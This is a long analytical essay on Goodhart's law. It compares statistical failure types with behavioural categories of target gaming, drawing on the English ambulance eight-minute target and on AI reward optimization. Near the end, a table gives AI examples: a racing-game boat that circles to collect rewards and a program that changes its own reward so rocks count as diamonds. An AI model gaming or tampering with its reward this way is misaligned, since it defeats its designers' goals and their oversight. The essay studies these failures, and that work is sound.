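- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p × Pr(G > t) / Pr(error > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

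As the cutoff t rises, the expected goal value of the accepted states then returns to the average for all states, so the regulator eventually does no better than choosing at random. The second result is that if the error's tails are lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value of the accepted states grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several combinations. The table shows four of them, again with independent errors. A power law is a common heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of an extreme value falls only as a power of its size.

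| Goal | Error | What happens as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The expected goal value keeps rising, and the correlation fades very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The expected goal value levels off below 1 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The expected goal value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The correlation approaches 1 |

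For the third combination, El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A state with a lower goal value needs a larger error to pass the cutoff, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. Accepted states with lower goal values therefore tend to score higher. Their formula for the average score of accepted states with goal value g is m + (m − g)/(β − 2), where m is the cutoff and β is the exponent of the power law. With β = 3.5 and a cutoff of 3, the average score is 5 for accepted states with the worst possible goal value, 0, and 4.3 for those with the best, 1.

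For the same combination, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection may become harmful once the accepted fraction falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all states. With a correlation of 0.9, the regulator should accept at least nearly half the candidates, and with 0.99, at least 14%. Accepting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply to every heavy-tailed error. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law but had a thinner tail than the error, the correlation turned negative only when the regulator accepted about one state in four million.

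As long as the error is independent of the goal, the expected goal value among states above any cutoff is at least the average for all states. Raising the cutoff can therefore undo the benefit of selection, but it cannot leave the regulator worse off, on average, than choosing at random.

That protection disappears when the size of the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, yet the expected goal value falls without limit as the cutoff rises. The error's tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores come from the worst states. They also simulated a recommendation program whose user gradually came to prefer whatever the program had already shown, an effect the metric underestimated. Metric and goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the program, but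 the version with the best metric had a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version with the best goal value. They present this result as suggestive, not as evidence about real systems.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and defined four outcomes by what happens as the cutoff rises:

- No Goodhart: the metric stays correlated with the goal, and the expected goal value approaches its maximum.
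- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal value still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the expected goal value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong: the expected goal value approaches its minimum.

The worked case, in which a score of 3 predicts 1.5, is benign. With normal distributions, it stays benign even if the goal and error are dependent, provided that the goal varies more than the error. In their 2024 paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a failure strong when the metric and goal become negatively correlated, so a uniform goal with power-law error is a strong case. Under the 2025 definitions, the same case is only weak, because the goal falls back to its average, not its minimum.

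*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the findings as a progression from benign to strong as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. This summary is fair when the error is independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi give a counterexample with dependent errors. In their model, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the expected goal value falls to its minimum of zero, faster when the error's tail is lighter. A regulator therefore needs to know which states produce the large errors as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

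### Extremal failure

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

The first is model insufficiency, in which the metric simplifies a more complicated relation. The paper writes this as M = G(s) + G′(s). It doesn't define the second term, but the natural reading is an error that varies with the state and is small within the range of the collected data. Suppose the goal is x − 0.05x², and the regulator has only seen values of x between 0 and 1. The squared term never exceeds 0.05 there, so the regulator reasonably uses x as its metric. Selection then pushes x to 20, where the metric is 20 but the goal is back at zero.

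The second is a change of regime. Here the regulator may have learned the relation perfectly for the range it observed, but a different relation holds beyond some point a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

One of the paper's examples is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit, so the same reading then goes with more damage than earlier data would suggest. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* has a more extreme version. The metric is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the goal equals the metric except at 1,000, where the goal is 0. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but a regulator that picks the highest score gets the only state where they differ.

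Limits on what is possible can have a similar effect. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the metric and the goal are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a large circle can occur. In a modest sample, the point with the highest metric value also does well on the goal, but in an enormous sample, that point is at the edge of the circle, where the metric is at its limit and the goal is close to zero.

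*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator has three possible answers to a prompt, and a program scores them by giving true acceptability a weight of 0.6 and an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.4.

| Answer | How often the generator produces it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
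| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the generator's ordinary output, score and acceptability correlate at about 0.88. If training makes the generator always produce the answer with the highest score, average acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

This case is hard to place in the scheme. The third answer is a rare state where the usual relation fails, which sounds extremal, but one could also treat the irrelevant feature as noise and call the failure regressional. Heavy-tailed error raises the same difficulty. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats it as regressional because the metric is still goal plus independent error. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines a failure as extremal when further optimization past some threshold makes the true outcome worse. By that definition, the failure would be extremal if heavy-tailed error caused the true outcome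 to fall again. Manheim and Garrabrant avoid the problem by using normally distributed noise in their regressional model, but people who apply the scheme to real data rarely know the error's distribution.

### Causal failure

Regressional and extremal failures can arise when a regulator only picks among existing states, but causal failure requires it to change something. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If it builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the model stops being accurate. The model was correct until the regulator acted, so the failure need not come from a misunderstanding.

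The paper describes three kinds of intervention, each with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

- **Shared cause.** Arrows run from a third variable, X, to both the metric and the goal, and the regulator sets X as high as it can. For example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which help on two different tests. Scores on both may well rise. But once every pupil has these skills, they no longer explain why some pupils score better than others, so one test becomes a worse guide to the other.
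- **Intermediary.** An arrow runs from the goal to X and another from X to the metric, and the regulator sets X. Suppose that safer factories have fewer accidents to report, and that a ministry counts the accident forms they send in. If the ministry makes the form longer, fewer forms will arrive, and nobody will be any safer. In the paper's model the regulator fixes X completely, which leaves metric and goal independent.
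- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. The grades then contain no information about learning, or less if the teacher changes only some of them.

A mistake about causes can lead to a failure that isn't causal. Suppose family income raises both pupils' test scores and their later earnings, and scores have no effect on earnings. Scores then predict earnings across the country but not among pupils from equally rich families, so an employer that selects by score within such a group gains nothing. The employer has misread the causal structure, but it has only selected, and Manheim and Garrabrant classify such errors as regressional or extremal. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expected causal failures to look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

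Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that causal failures are the hardest of these three types to prevent. A regulator can limit regressional and extremal failures by optimizing less hard and by checking results independently before it moves into unfamiliar conditions. But causal structure is difficult to infer even from randomized trials, and some effects appear only after a long delay. A government that kills birds to protect crops may discover too late that the birds were also eating insects. Manheim adds that choosing low-impact actions helps little, because the regulator would use the same mistaken model to predict the impact.

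Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) formalize this type further in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They distinguish three causal structures in which a learning program that doesn't know the structure ends up optimizing something other than the goal. One is the ordinary case of a hidden shared cause.

### Adversarial failure

In the first three types, only the regulator acts. Adversarial failure also involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type by whether the regulator has tried to change what the agent wants.

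In adversarial misalignment it hasn't. The agent makes its own selection first, knowing what metric the regulator will use afterwards. The paper's model, which it calls Campbell's law, has one equation for the regulator's metric and one for the agent's:

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

In a toy example, a ministry funds whichever building project has the best forecast, and a contractor seeking profit decides which projects to submit. The contractor's metric is profit multiplied by forecast error, X, and it submits the projects that score highest. Many of these are profitable projects with forecasts that are too optimistic. Others are loss-making projects with forecasts that are too pessimistic, but the ministry rejects those because it picks the best forecast. The ministry therefore funds a project that suits the contractor, even though the contractor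 has falsified nothing and the ministry has applied its own metric correctly. If forecast errors average zero, the contractor's metric is uncorrelated with profit across all possible projects and correlates with it only among those the ministry is likely to choose.

The other subtypes are cobra effects, which take their name from a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In these cases the regulator attaches an incentive to its metric, which changes what the agent wants:

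agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

In a normal cobra effect, the agent then raises the metric through a cause that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant, such as cobra breeding. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, which makes a regressional or extremal failure worse.

The second kind is harder to picture, and a commenter on *New paper expanding on the goodhart taxonomy*, the post announcing the paper, asked for a concrete example. One possible example is a recruitment agency that earns a bonus based on its candidates' test scores. It could test a thousand people and send the employer the ten with the highest scores. This changes nobody's ability or score, but the employer sees ten scores that owe far more to luck than those of ordinary applicants.

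The same reader described a grant-maker who wants practical applications and gives priority to proposals that promise them. The researchers care only about theory, so they write about applications and carry on as before. The reader thought this was adversarial misalignment but wasn't sure. It probably is, if the researchers' aims have stayed the same. But a grant is also a reward for a high score, so the grant-maker has arguably given the researchers a new aim, which would make it a cobra effect. We would have to know what the researchers want to choose between the two.

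### Two principles of division

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that the scheme mixes two ways of dividing cases, defining the regressional and extremal types statistically but the adversarial type by who is involved. When categories are defined in different terms, it is hard to prove that they don't overlap or that they cover every case.

The paper's own categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents produce adversarial failures through the earlier types, by making noise worse, pushing the metric into an extreme range, or intervening on a cause. The recruitment agency's case is both adversarial and regressional. A footnote to the example of the altered grades says that the case is causal if the teacher is the regulator and a different type if the teacher is an agent. Either way, the teacher does the same thing to the same grades, and the grades lose their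 connection with learning in the same way.

The post largely sets this objection aside, because metric failure may be too varied for any single formal definition. It still describes "adversarial" as too broad, and suggests dividing it by how the regulator got the incentive wrong. Sometimes the best possible score corresponds to a bad outcome. In other cases the best score is fine, but the incentives on the way there point in the wrong direction. For example, a program learning to move around a room received many penalties and few rewards, so it learned to leave the room at once, which ended the trial with a score of zero. The agent may also have so much influence over the reported score that deceiving the regulator is easier than doing the work.

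Manheim replied in December 2019 that the 2018 paper had already acknowledged that the adversarial type was less clear than the others. He had tried to improve on it in a separate paper on failures among several agents, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with less success than he had hoped. But he firmly concluded that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

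This reply amounts to conceding the objection. If every adversarial failure is also regressional, extremal or causal, then "adversarial" describes who broke the link rather than a fourth way for it to break, and one can ask who broke the link in any failure. The scheme would be tidier with three mechanisms and a separate note on whether an agent with other goals was involved. The causal type would then need a small change, since the paper defines it by the regulator's action, and an agent can also intervene on a metric.

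### Errors in a causal diagram

Another scheme avoids the mixture by having no category for agents. Mateusz describes it in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, and credits the ideas to a colleague, Justin. The post was online by 25 March 2025.

It starts from a diagram with three main variables. The regulator changes an intervention variable, which affects the target, meaning the thing it cares about, and the target affects the measure. Each variable depends on its causes through some function, plus a random component. The regulator can be wrong about any part of this:

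- **Structure:** which variables affect which. Drug developers long aimed at the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
- **Function:** how one variable depends on another. Doctors used to advise parents to keep small children away from allergens, which turned out to have the opposite of the intended effect.
- **Randomness:** how the random components are distributed. A planner who assumes that very severe accidents are rarer than they really are will prepare too little for them.

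The post then gives three reasons the regulator could be wrong. It may have learned something false from the start (a learning failure), or the world may have changed between learning and acting (a transfer failure). The regulator's own action may also have changed the relation it was relying on, which the post calls a non-interference failure. Combining these three reasons with the three parts of the diagram gives nine categories.

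An appendix translates Garrabrant's types into this scheme. Causal failures are errors of structure, and extremal failures are a special case of errors of function. In adversarial failures, the world at the time of action differs from the world the regulator learned about. The post represents regressional failures with an extra arrow from the intervention to the measure, bypassing the target.

The last translation doesn't work well. When a coach picks tall players, the choice doesn't affect anyone's height. Likewise, selecting on a sum of skill and luck favors lucky players without making anyone luckier. The post lists failure to allow for regression to the mean under randomness, where one would expect this case to be. The mismatch probably arises because the scheme is built around interventions, while much of what regulators do with metrics is selection.

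In other respects the scheme is more consistent than Garrabrant's. All nine categories describe the same kind of thing, a mistake in the regulator's model, and each suggests what the regulator should find out next. The scheme also gives a clear answer to the dispute over regressional failure. It counts a disappointing result as a failure only if the regulator would have acted differently had it understood what happened. In the worked case with equal noise, a regulator that learns to halve every score would still pick the same state, so the result is not a failure. The result is a failure in Neyman's batch of precise and noisy trials, because there the regulator would pick different treatments.

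Leaving out agents hides a difference that matters when the regulator tries to correct its mistake. If windmills have slowed the wind, the regulator can measure the wind again and use the new figures. It can also learn that people have started breeding cobras, but its next rule will give them a reason to look for another way to profit. The post nearly makes this point when it warns that a plan designed for random noise will probably fail if an opponent chooses the noise. But it treats this as an error about randomness, while its appendix describes adversarial failure in general as a change in the world between learning and acting. One could equally call cobra breeding a non-interference failure, since the regulator's own reward caused it. A regulator could correctly record the breeding under any of these headings without noting that the breeders will respond to whatever it does next.

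## Sorting the same cases under both schemes

Nobody seems to have published a full mapping between the lists of behaviors and the four mechanisms. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes both Manheim and Garrabrant's types and the three Soviet categories that Bevan and Hood use, but in separate passages. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, two AI safety researchers, matched the four types to a classification of problems in AI systems, not to the behavior of people being measured.

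Bevan and Hamblin list six problems with the English star ratings, covering both kinds of failure. They call four of them "essentially statistical", and the other two, gaming and damaged morale, concern behavior. But one of the four statistical problems is also behavioral. Agents respond to targets that leave out important parts of the job, which is the same failure as tunnel vision.

Most of the translation below is therefore original analysis. The last column of the table shows where a match has some published support.

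### From behavior to mechanism

| Behavior | Nearest mechanism | Fit | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Causal, by metric manipulation | Good | Manheim and Garrabrant's example of altered grades |
| Measure fixation | Causal, by intervening between goal and metric | Good in most cases | None |
| Misinterpretation | Regressional, with the regulator making the error | Good | None for the match, though it uses one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models |
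| Gaming | Adversarial | Good, but uninformative | Garrabrant's original post uses the same word, more broadly |
| Tunnel vision | Extremal, or a cobra effect | Strained | Krakovna and Kumar class a similar AI problem as extremal |
| Suboptimization | As for tunnel vision | Strained | None |
| Ossification | Extremal, by change of regime | Strained | None |
| Myopia | None | Poor | None |
| Ratchet effect | None | The link does not break | None |
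| Threshold effect | None | The link does not break | None |

**Misrepresentation** is the easiest case to sort. Reporting a false departure time is metric manipulation, just as altering a grade is. The only adjustment is that an agent, rather than the regulator, does it. If the agent is responding to an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect.

**Measure fixation** usually fits too. Quick first contact with a patient normally means enough clinical staff are on duty. A hospital that employs a "hello nurse" achieves quick contact without ensuring there are enough clinical staff, so it has intervened at a point between the goal and the metric. But the heading also covers cases that work differently. Goddard and Smith suggest that a two-week limit on waits for suspected cancer may favor people who might have cancer over people who do, and so lengthen the average wait for those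 who do. Here the first appointments do come sooner, but the harm falls on patients further along.

For **misinterpretation**, the useful model is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, in which the metric depends on both the goal and something else, X. Suppose a school's test scores are the sum of its teaching quality and its pupils' advantages, which are independent and normally distributed, and that advantages have four times the variance of quality. A school that scores ten points above average then probably has teaching worth only two points above average. A minister who attributes all ten points to good teaching makes a regressional error, and the school has done nothing to cause it. Statisticians can measure pupils' advantages and subtract them, which they can't do with pure luck, so the minister can do better than shrinking every school's score toward the average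 by the same proportion.

Goddard and colleagues also separate this problem from the rest. They sort the unintended effects by the stage at which they arise: measuring performance, analyzing the figures or acting on them. They place only faulty inference at the analysis stage. Gaming is at the action stage, and misrepresentation is at both the measurement and action stages.

**Gaming**, which Smith defines as changing behavior to gain a strategic advantage, matches the adversarial type because both definitions require foresight. But the match adds little because both terms mainly identify who broke the link.

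**Tunnel vision** looks extremal at first, because the metric simplifies the goal and pressure exposes the simplification. Krakovna and Kumar reason this way about side effects in AI, such as a machine that breaks a vase because its reward ignores vases. But tunnel vision doesn't need extreme values. Suppose a hospital spends m staff hours on measured work and u hours on unmeasured work, with diminishing returns to both:

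metric = √m, goal = √m + √u

If every hospital splits its hours evenly, the goal is always twice the metric. A hospital with 128 hours scores 8, and its work is worth 16. Suppose a hospital with 100 hours moves 14 of them to the measured side, giving a split of 64 and 36. Its score rises from 7.1 to 8, while the value of its work falls from 14.1 to 14. A score of 8 is ordinary, but the split has changed, and the regulator had no reason to think about the split because it had been the same everywhere. This is closer to a normal cobra effect, in which the agent alters a cause that the regulator assumed was constant. The case becomes extremal only if the hospital goes much further, for example by spending all 100 hours on measured work, which gives it a score of 10 and work worth 10.

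The arithmetic for **suboptimization** is the same, except that the neglected work belongs to somebody else. Goddard and Smith give the example of a target for shorter hospital stays, which shifts work to family doctors and social services. They recommend making all the agencies jointly responsible for the result. A regulator who knew only that the metric omitted a term would have no particular reason to consider this remedy.

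**Ossification** resembles a change of regime. A high rate of day surgery indicated good gynecology until doctors could treat the same patients without admitting them. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, selection pushes the metric into a region where a different relation holds. Here, the relation changed because medical practice advanced and the metric wasn't updated.

**Myopia** has no clear counterpart, because the states in these models have no dates. Goddard and Smith mention a drug that helps people stop smoking, which strains a family doctor's budget this year but may save money and lives later. Neglecting such benefits could be classed as tunnel vision, with future health as the unmeasured work, but that would leave out the manager who neglects the future because she expects to be in another job by then. Goddard and Smith's suggestion of nurturing long careers addresses that motive.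 Manheim and Garrabrant mention "myopic consideration of goals" among the errors in machine learning but don't assign it to a type.

**Ratchet effects** are a more basic problem for the translation. Suppose a factory that could make 120 tractors makes 105, to avoid a higher target next year. The count is accurate and each tractor is as useful to the ministry as before, so the link between metric and goal is intact, but the ministry has lost 15 tractors. One could reasonably say that the ministry's real goal was to learn the factory's capacity, and that the manager manipulated output as a metric for capacity. But that description requires a second year, in which the ministry uses the first year's figure, and the four types cover only one year.

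Most **threshold effects** also leave the link intact. A hospital that lets its performance slip from 98% to a target of 95% can report 95% truthfully. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator accepts every state at or above a cutoff. That rule makes slipping attractive, but no agent in the model decides how far above the cutoff to stay. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* uses a tax to illustrate badly shaped incentives. Suppose people who earn up to $50,000 pay 10% of their whole income, and people who earn more pay 15% of theirs. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while someone who earns $51,000 keeps $43,350. Anyone near the line has a reason not to cross it, even if the tax office measures every income perfectly.

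### From mechanism to behavior

Garrabrant's original post illustrates all four types with height and basketball:

- Regressional: a random person who is seven feet tall is probably worse at basketball than the best professional, who may be much shorter.
- Extremal: Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces and would have struggled to play.
- Causal: somebody who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
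- Adversarial: players who hope to turn professional lie about their height.

Only the last of these would appear in a list of what people do when they are measured. Wadlow did nothing to deceive a scout, and the person who takes up basketball misleads only themselves.

Thomas and Uminsky give a similar medical example. Researchers looked for entries in patients' records that predicted a later stroke, and among the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The data recorded diagnoses of stroke rather than strokes themselves, and patients are diagnosed only if they see a doctor and get the right tests. The model was largely picking out people who used health care a lot. In the mechanism scheme, health care use was a shared cause of the earlier entries and the later diagnosis. In the behavior scheme, the case fits only under misinterpretation, a heading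 that would also have to cover the minister's error about schools and every other mistake in reading figures.

Extremal failure can occur with or without misbehavior. Several American states use software to grade essays by features such as vocabulary and sentence length. Thomas and Uminsky report that computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words gets good marks. A student who submitted such text to pass a course would be engaging in measure fixation, but the software fails for the same reason when nobody is trying to earn a grade.

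Causal failure can begin with the regulator. The Bank of England helped to disrupt its own money equation through its decision to drop its limits on bank lending, not through any wrongdoing by the banks.

Adversarial failure has the opposite problem, since it could correspond to almost any behavior on the list. An inspector who knows that an agent broke the link on purpose still doesn't know whether to look for false records, neglected patients or a push timed for March.

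### The ambulance target under both schemes

The target that English ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening (category A) calls within eight minutes had a medical basis. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study of cardiac arrests in Scotland between 1991 and 1998, in which 6% of patients ambulances reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching patients in eight or five minutes would raise survival to between 8% and 10%. Officials suggested that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year.

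Survival depends on every minute, but the target measures only whether an ambulance arrives within eight minutes. Inspectors reported a common view among staff that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the patient was saved. The classifications in this table are this report's own, except that the inspectors and Bevan and Hamblin called some of the responses gaming.

| What happened | Behavior | Mechanism |
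|---|---|---|
| Staff altered recorded response times | Misrepresentation | Metric manipulation |
| Staff downgraded calls after arriving late | Misrepresentation | Selection: late calls drop out of the count |
| Some trusts started the clock late or used clocks that disagreed | Misrepresentation, or none | Error in the recorded time |
| One trust's staff entered times to the nearest minute | None | Error in the recorded time |
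| Trusts could put urgent requests from family doctors behind category A calls | Tunnel vision | The metric omits other patients |
| Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns | Output distortion | A real change in response times, which helps some patients and harms others |
| The regulator compared trusts that defined category A differently | Misinterpretation | The metric has an additional cause |

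Misrepresentation works through two mechanisms here. Suppose a trust has 100 category A calls and reaches 70 in time. It can reach 75% by altering five recorded times. It can also move seven of the late calls to a lower category, which leaves 70 successes out of 93, or 75.3%. An auditor who checks times against the telephone log will catch the altered entries. The downgraded calls have accurate times, so to find them the auditor would need to check whether each patient's condition justified the new category.

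Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms also did this in advance, by putting a call in category A only if they thought an ambulance could arrive within eight minutes. That would be a non-causal cobra effect, because the control room neither speeds up an ambulance nor changes a recorded time. Inspectors found hard evidence only once that categories had been manipulated. But in 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's urgency after the job was done.

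Conversely, very different behavior can lead to the same mechanism, an error in the recorded time. In Wiltshire, control-room staff manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Other services didn't start the clock as soon as a call came in, or hadn't synchronized the switchboard's clock with the paramedics' clocks. These practices made the figures unreliable whether or not anyone intended it.

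The trust with rounded times is the clearest innocent case. Its response times had a spike at every minute, not just at eight, and Bevan and Hamblin attribute this to poor recording systems. The rounding probably still helped its score. If an entry of exactly eight minutes counted as a success, rounding 8:20 down would turn a failure into a success, while a 7:40 response rounded up to eight minutes would still count as a success.

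For their main test, the inspectors took trusts whose figures had a clear break at eight minutes and fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00. They used this line to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the suspect trusts, the actual number was outside the 95% prediction interval. This is good evidence that somebody moved calls across the eight-minute mark, but it doesn't show who did it or why. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved reported performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. That estimate covers only manual corrections, so it leaves out downgraded calls and clocks that were started late.

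Moving ambulances into towns is the hardest case, because neither scheme can classify it until the regulator has decided on its goal. The recorded times would be true, and most patients might be better off, because most calls come from towns. The move could be a success if the goal is to save as many lives as possible, but it is a failure if everyone with the same need should have the same chance of help. Bevan and Hamblin call it a logical response that trades equity for efficiency, and doubt that the people who framed the policy would have accepted it.

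### What each translation loses

Somebody who converts a behavior into one of the four mechanisms loses four kinds of information:

- **Motive.** An altered entry in Wiltshire and an unsynchronized clock elsewhere can produce the same error in the same column. Only one of them is a disciplinary matter.
- **Time.** Goddard and Smith warn that family doctors may underperform in a baseline year to get a modest prescribing target afterwards. The low figure for the baseline year is correct, and makes sense only in the light of the year that follows.
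- **Reward shape.** Suppose a service with one spare crew can cut one response from 8:30 to 7:59, or another from 13 minutes to nine. If every minute matters equally, the second is worth nearly eight times as much to patients. Only the first raises the score.
- **Responsibility.** The hospitals that kept patients queuing in ambulances could make those ambulances late for their next calls. An error term in the ambulance figures would not identify the hospital as the cause.

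Translating in the other direction, from mechanism to what agents do, loses information about the size of the noise. A minister who sees a league table's failure classified as "misinterpretation" learns that the table is misleading, but not whether to discount a school's lead by a tenth or by four-fifths.

Classifying failures by what agents do also hides extrapolation. The Scottish survival estimates came from patients in the 1990s, before the service reorganized around the eight-minute target. They may not hold after the reorganization, because the data don't cover those conditions, but someone listing misbehavior would have no reason to check.

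Classifying by what agents do also hides causal structure. The hello nurse and the two-week cancer limit are both examples of measure fixation, but only the limit changes the order in which patients are treated. This matters to a regulator deciding whether to tighten either target, because a tighter cancer limit could harm patients, while a tighter contact time would mostly waste money.

### How the label changes the remedy

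Scholars who start from behavior tend to recommend changes in how the regulator deals with people. Goddard and Smith list 11 techniques and mark the effect of each on nine unintended consequences. Only involving staff at every level and using indicators flexibly, without relying on them alone for control, get a positive mark for all nine. They recommend audit for misrepresentation, and for gaming they recommend comparing an organization with similar ones rather than with its own past.

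Bevan and Hood propose adding uncertainty to how performance is measured. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed sets them off. A health regulator could likewise publish its procedures in advance and reveal the details of a measurement only afterwards. Bevan and Hood also want independent checks on data and more in-person visits, partly because staff talk to inspectors. In studies of nursing homes in the United States and Australia, inspection teams rarely left without a useful tip-off.

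Remedies based on mechanism concern the estimate and how hard the regulator optimizes for it. For regressional failure, Garrabrant recommends a metric more closely correlated with the goal, and a second metric with independent errors if the regulator also needs to assess its choice accurately. For extremal failure, he recommends options that score well but not so high that they fall outside the familiar range. One way to do this is a quantilizer, a program that picks at random from the best-scoring share of a trusted set of options. Thomas and Uminsky note that this sacrifices some performance and requires knowing beforehand which options are safe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for limiting optimization pressure in general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance how much pressure is too much.

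The two approaches can conflict over how much pressure to put on managers. When the Welsh ambulance service missed the 75% target, the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those targets too. Its problems included old vehicles and inflexible shifts as well as weak incentives. Still, Bevan and Hamblin conclude that managers are unlikely to take a system seriously if it gives them no reason to game it. They would keep the pressure and build in defenses against gaming.

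Part of this conflict comes from using "pressure" to mean two things. In the mechanism models, pressure is higher when the regulator accepts a smaller share of the options. In the study of the star ratings, it is higher when managers have more to lose. A regulator can change one without the other, for example by no longer ranking trusts on differences that are mostly noise while still dismissing managers who falsify records.

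A better estimator can fail if an agent knows about it. After the family doctor Harold Shipman's murders came to light, an inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths among doctors' patients. Applied to past records, the method would have identified him in 1988. But when those records were made, Shipman didn't know that anyone would use them this way. Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the thresholds, he would probably have kept his numbers below them, while many innocent doctors fell under suspicion.

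Sanctions can fail in the opposite way, by punishing noise. Bevan and Hood discuss surgeons whose patients die in about 2% of operations, so that a single extra death changes a surgeon's figures dramatically. If surgeons each perform 100 operations with a true risk of 2%, about one in seven will have four or more deaths by luck alone, at least double the expected two. If a bad year can end a career, a good surgeon has a reason to refuse the riskiest patients, who may have the most to gain. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that surgeons do this. Here regressional failure helps cause the misbehavior, and pooling several years of data might prevent more of it than an audit would.

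Some remedies work under either diagnosis. Bevan and Hamblin suggest that ambulance services also report how often crews restart the circulation of patients in cardiac arrest. If response times improved and this figure didn't, an inspector would have a reason to investigate, without first needing to know whether the cause was fraud, rounding or a relation between speed and survival that no longer held.

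### When people tried to sort real cases

Ben Pace, a writer on the forum where Garrabrant had posted, applied the four types to one proxy, the use of agreement with other people as a sign of good reasoning. He had trouble classifying the effect of power. People agree more readily with their boss, so a manager who relies on agreement may come to see gaining power as a way to reason better. Pace first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. It seemed adversarial to him if subordinates flatter the manager on purpose, but closer to selecting on noise if the manager just learns that acting important brings agreement. Choosing between these depends on who is trying to do what, which three of the four types leave out.

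Pace also found that regressional and extremal examples often came in pairs that differed only in degree. Overrating people who share one's background would be regressional, while creating an exact copy of oneself to agree with would be extremal. He kept the distinction anyway, because only a warning about the first is useful to real people.

Readers of Garrabrant's post disagreed with him too. One thought a standard example of regressional failure was extremal instead. Another argued that the human taste for sugar, which Garrabrant considered extremal, was not an example of Goodhart's law.

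Researchers also use the label "causal" differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example of causal failure in which a scoring program learns to favor long answers, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not count this as causal, because the regulator only selects. A count of causal failures across the literature would therefore depend on which paper's usage the researcher followed.

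Krakovna and Kumar made the most systematic attempt. They started from a scheme that distinguishes what a designer ideally wants, what the designer specifies, and what the system's behavior reveals. To fit the four types, they had to add two intermediate levels: the best specification a chosen formal language allows, and the code that actually runs.

| Where the gap opens | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
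| Between the ideal and the best specification the language allows | Regressional | A reward that can only approximate the designer's wishes |
| Between that best specification and the one the designer writes | Extremal | A boat in a racing game circles to hit the same rewards repeatedly |
| Between the written specification and the running code | Causal | A program meant to collect diamonds changes its reward so that rocks count too |

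They couldn't find a place for adversarial failure, because an adversary can exploit any of these gaps. They were also unsure that the line between regressional and extremal was in the right place. In their causal type the AI system intervenes, whereas in Manheim and Garrabrant's the regulator does. In a later review, one of the two wrote that the mapping had clarified the concepts, since the parts that were hard to match were the ones they had found most confusing. But few people had proposed alternatives, which the reviewer took as a sign that connecting such schemes was less valuable than expected. That may be too pessimistic, since a mapping can be useful even if few readers want to contribute to it.

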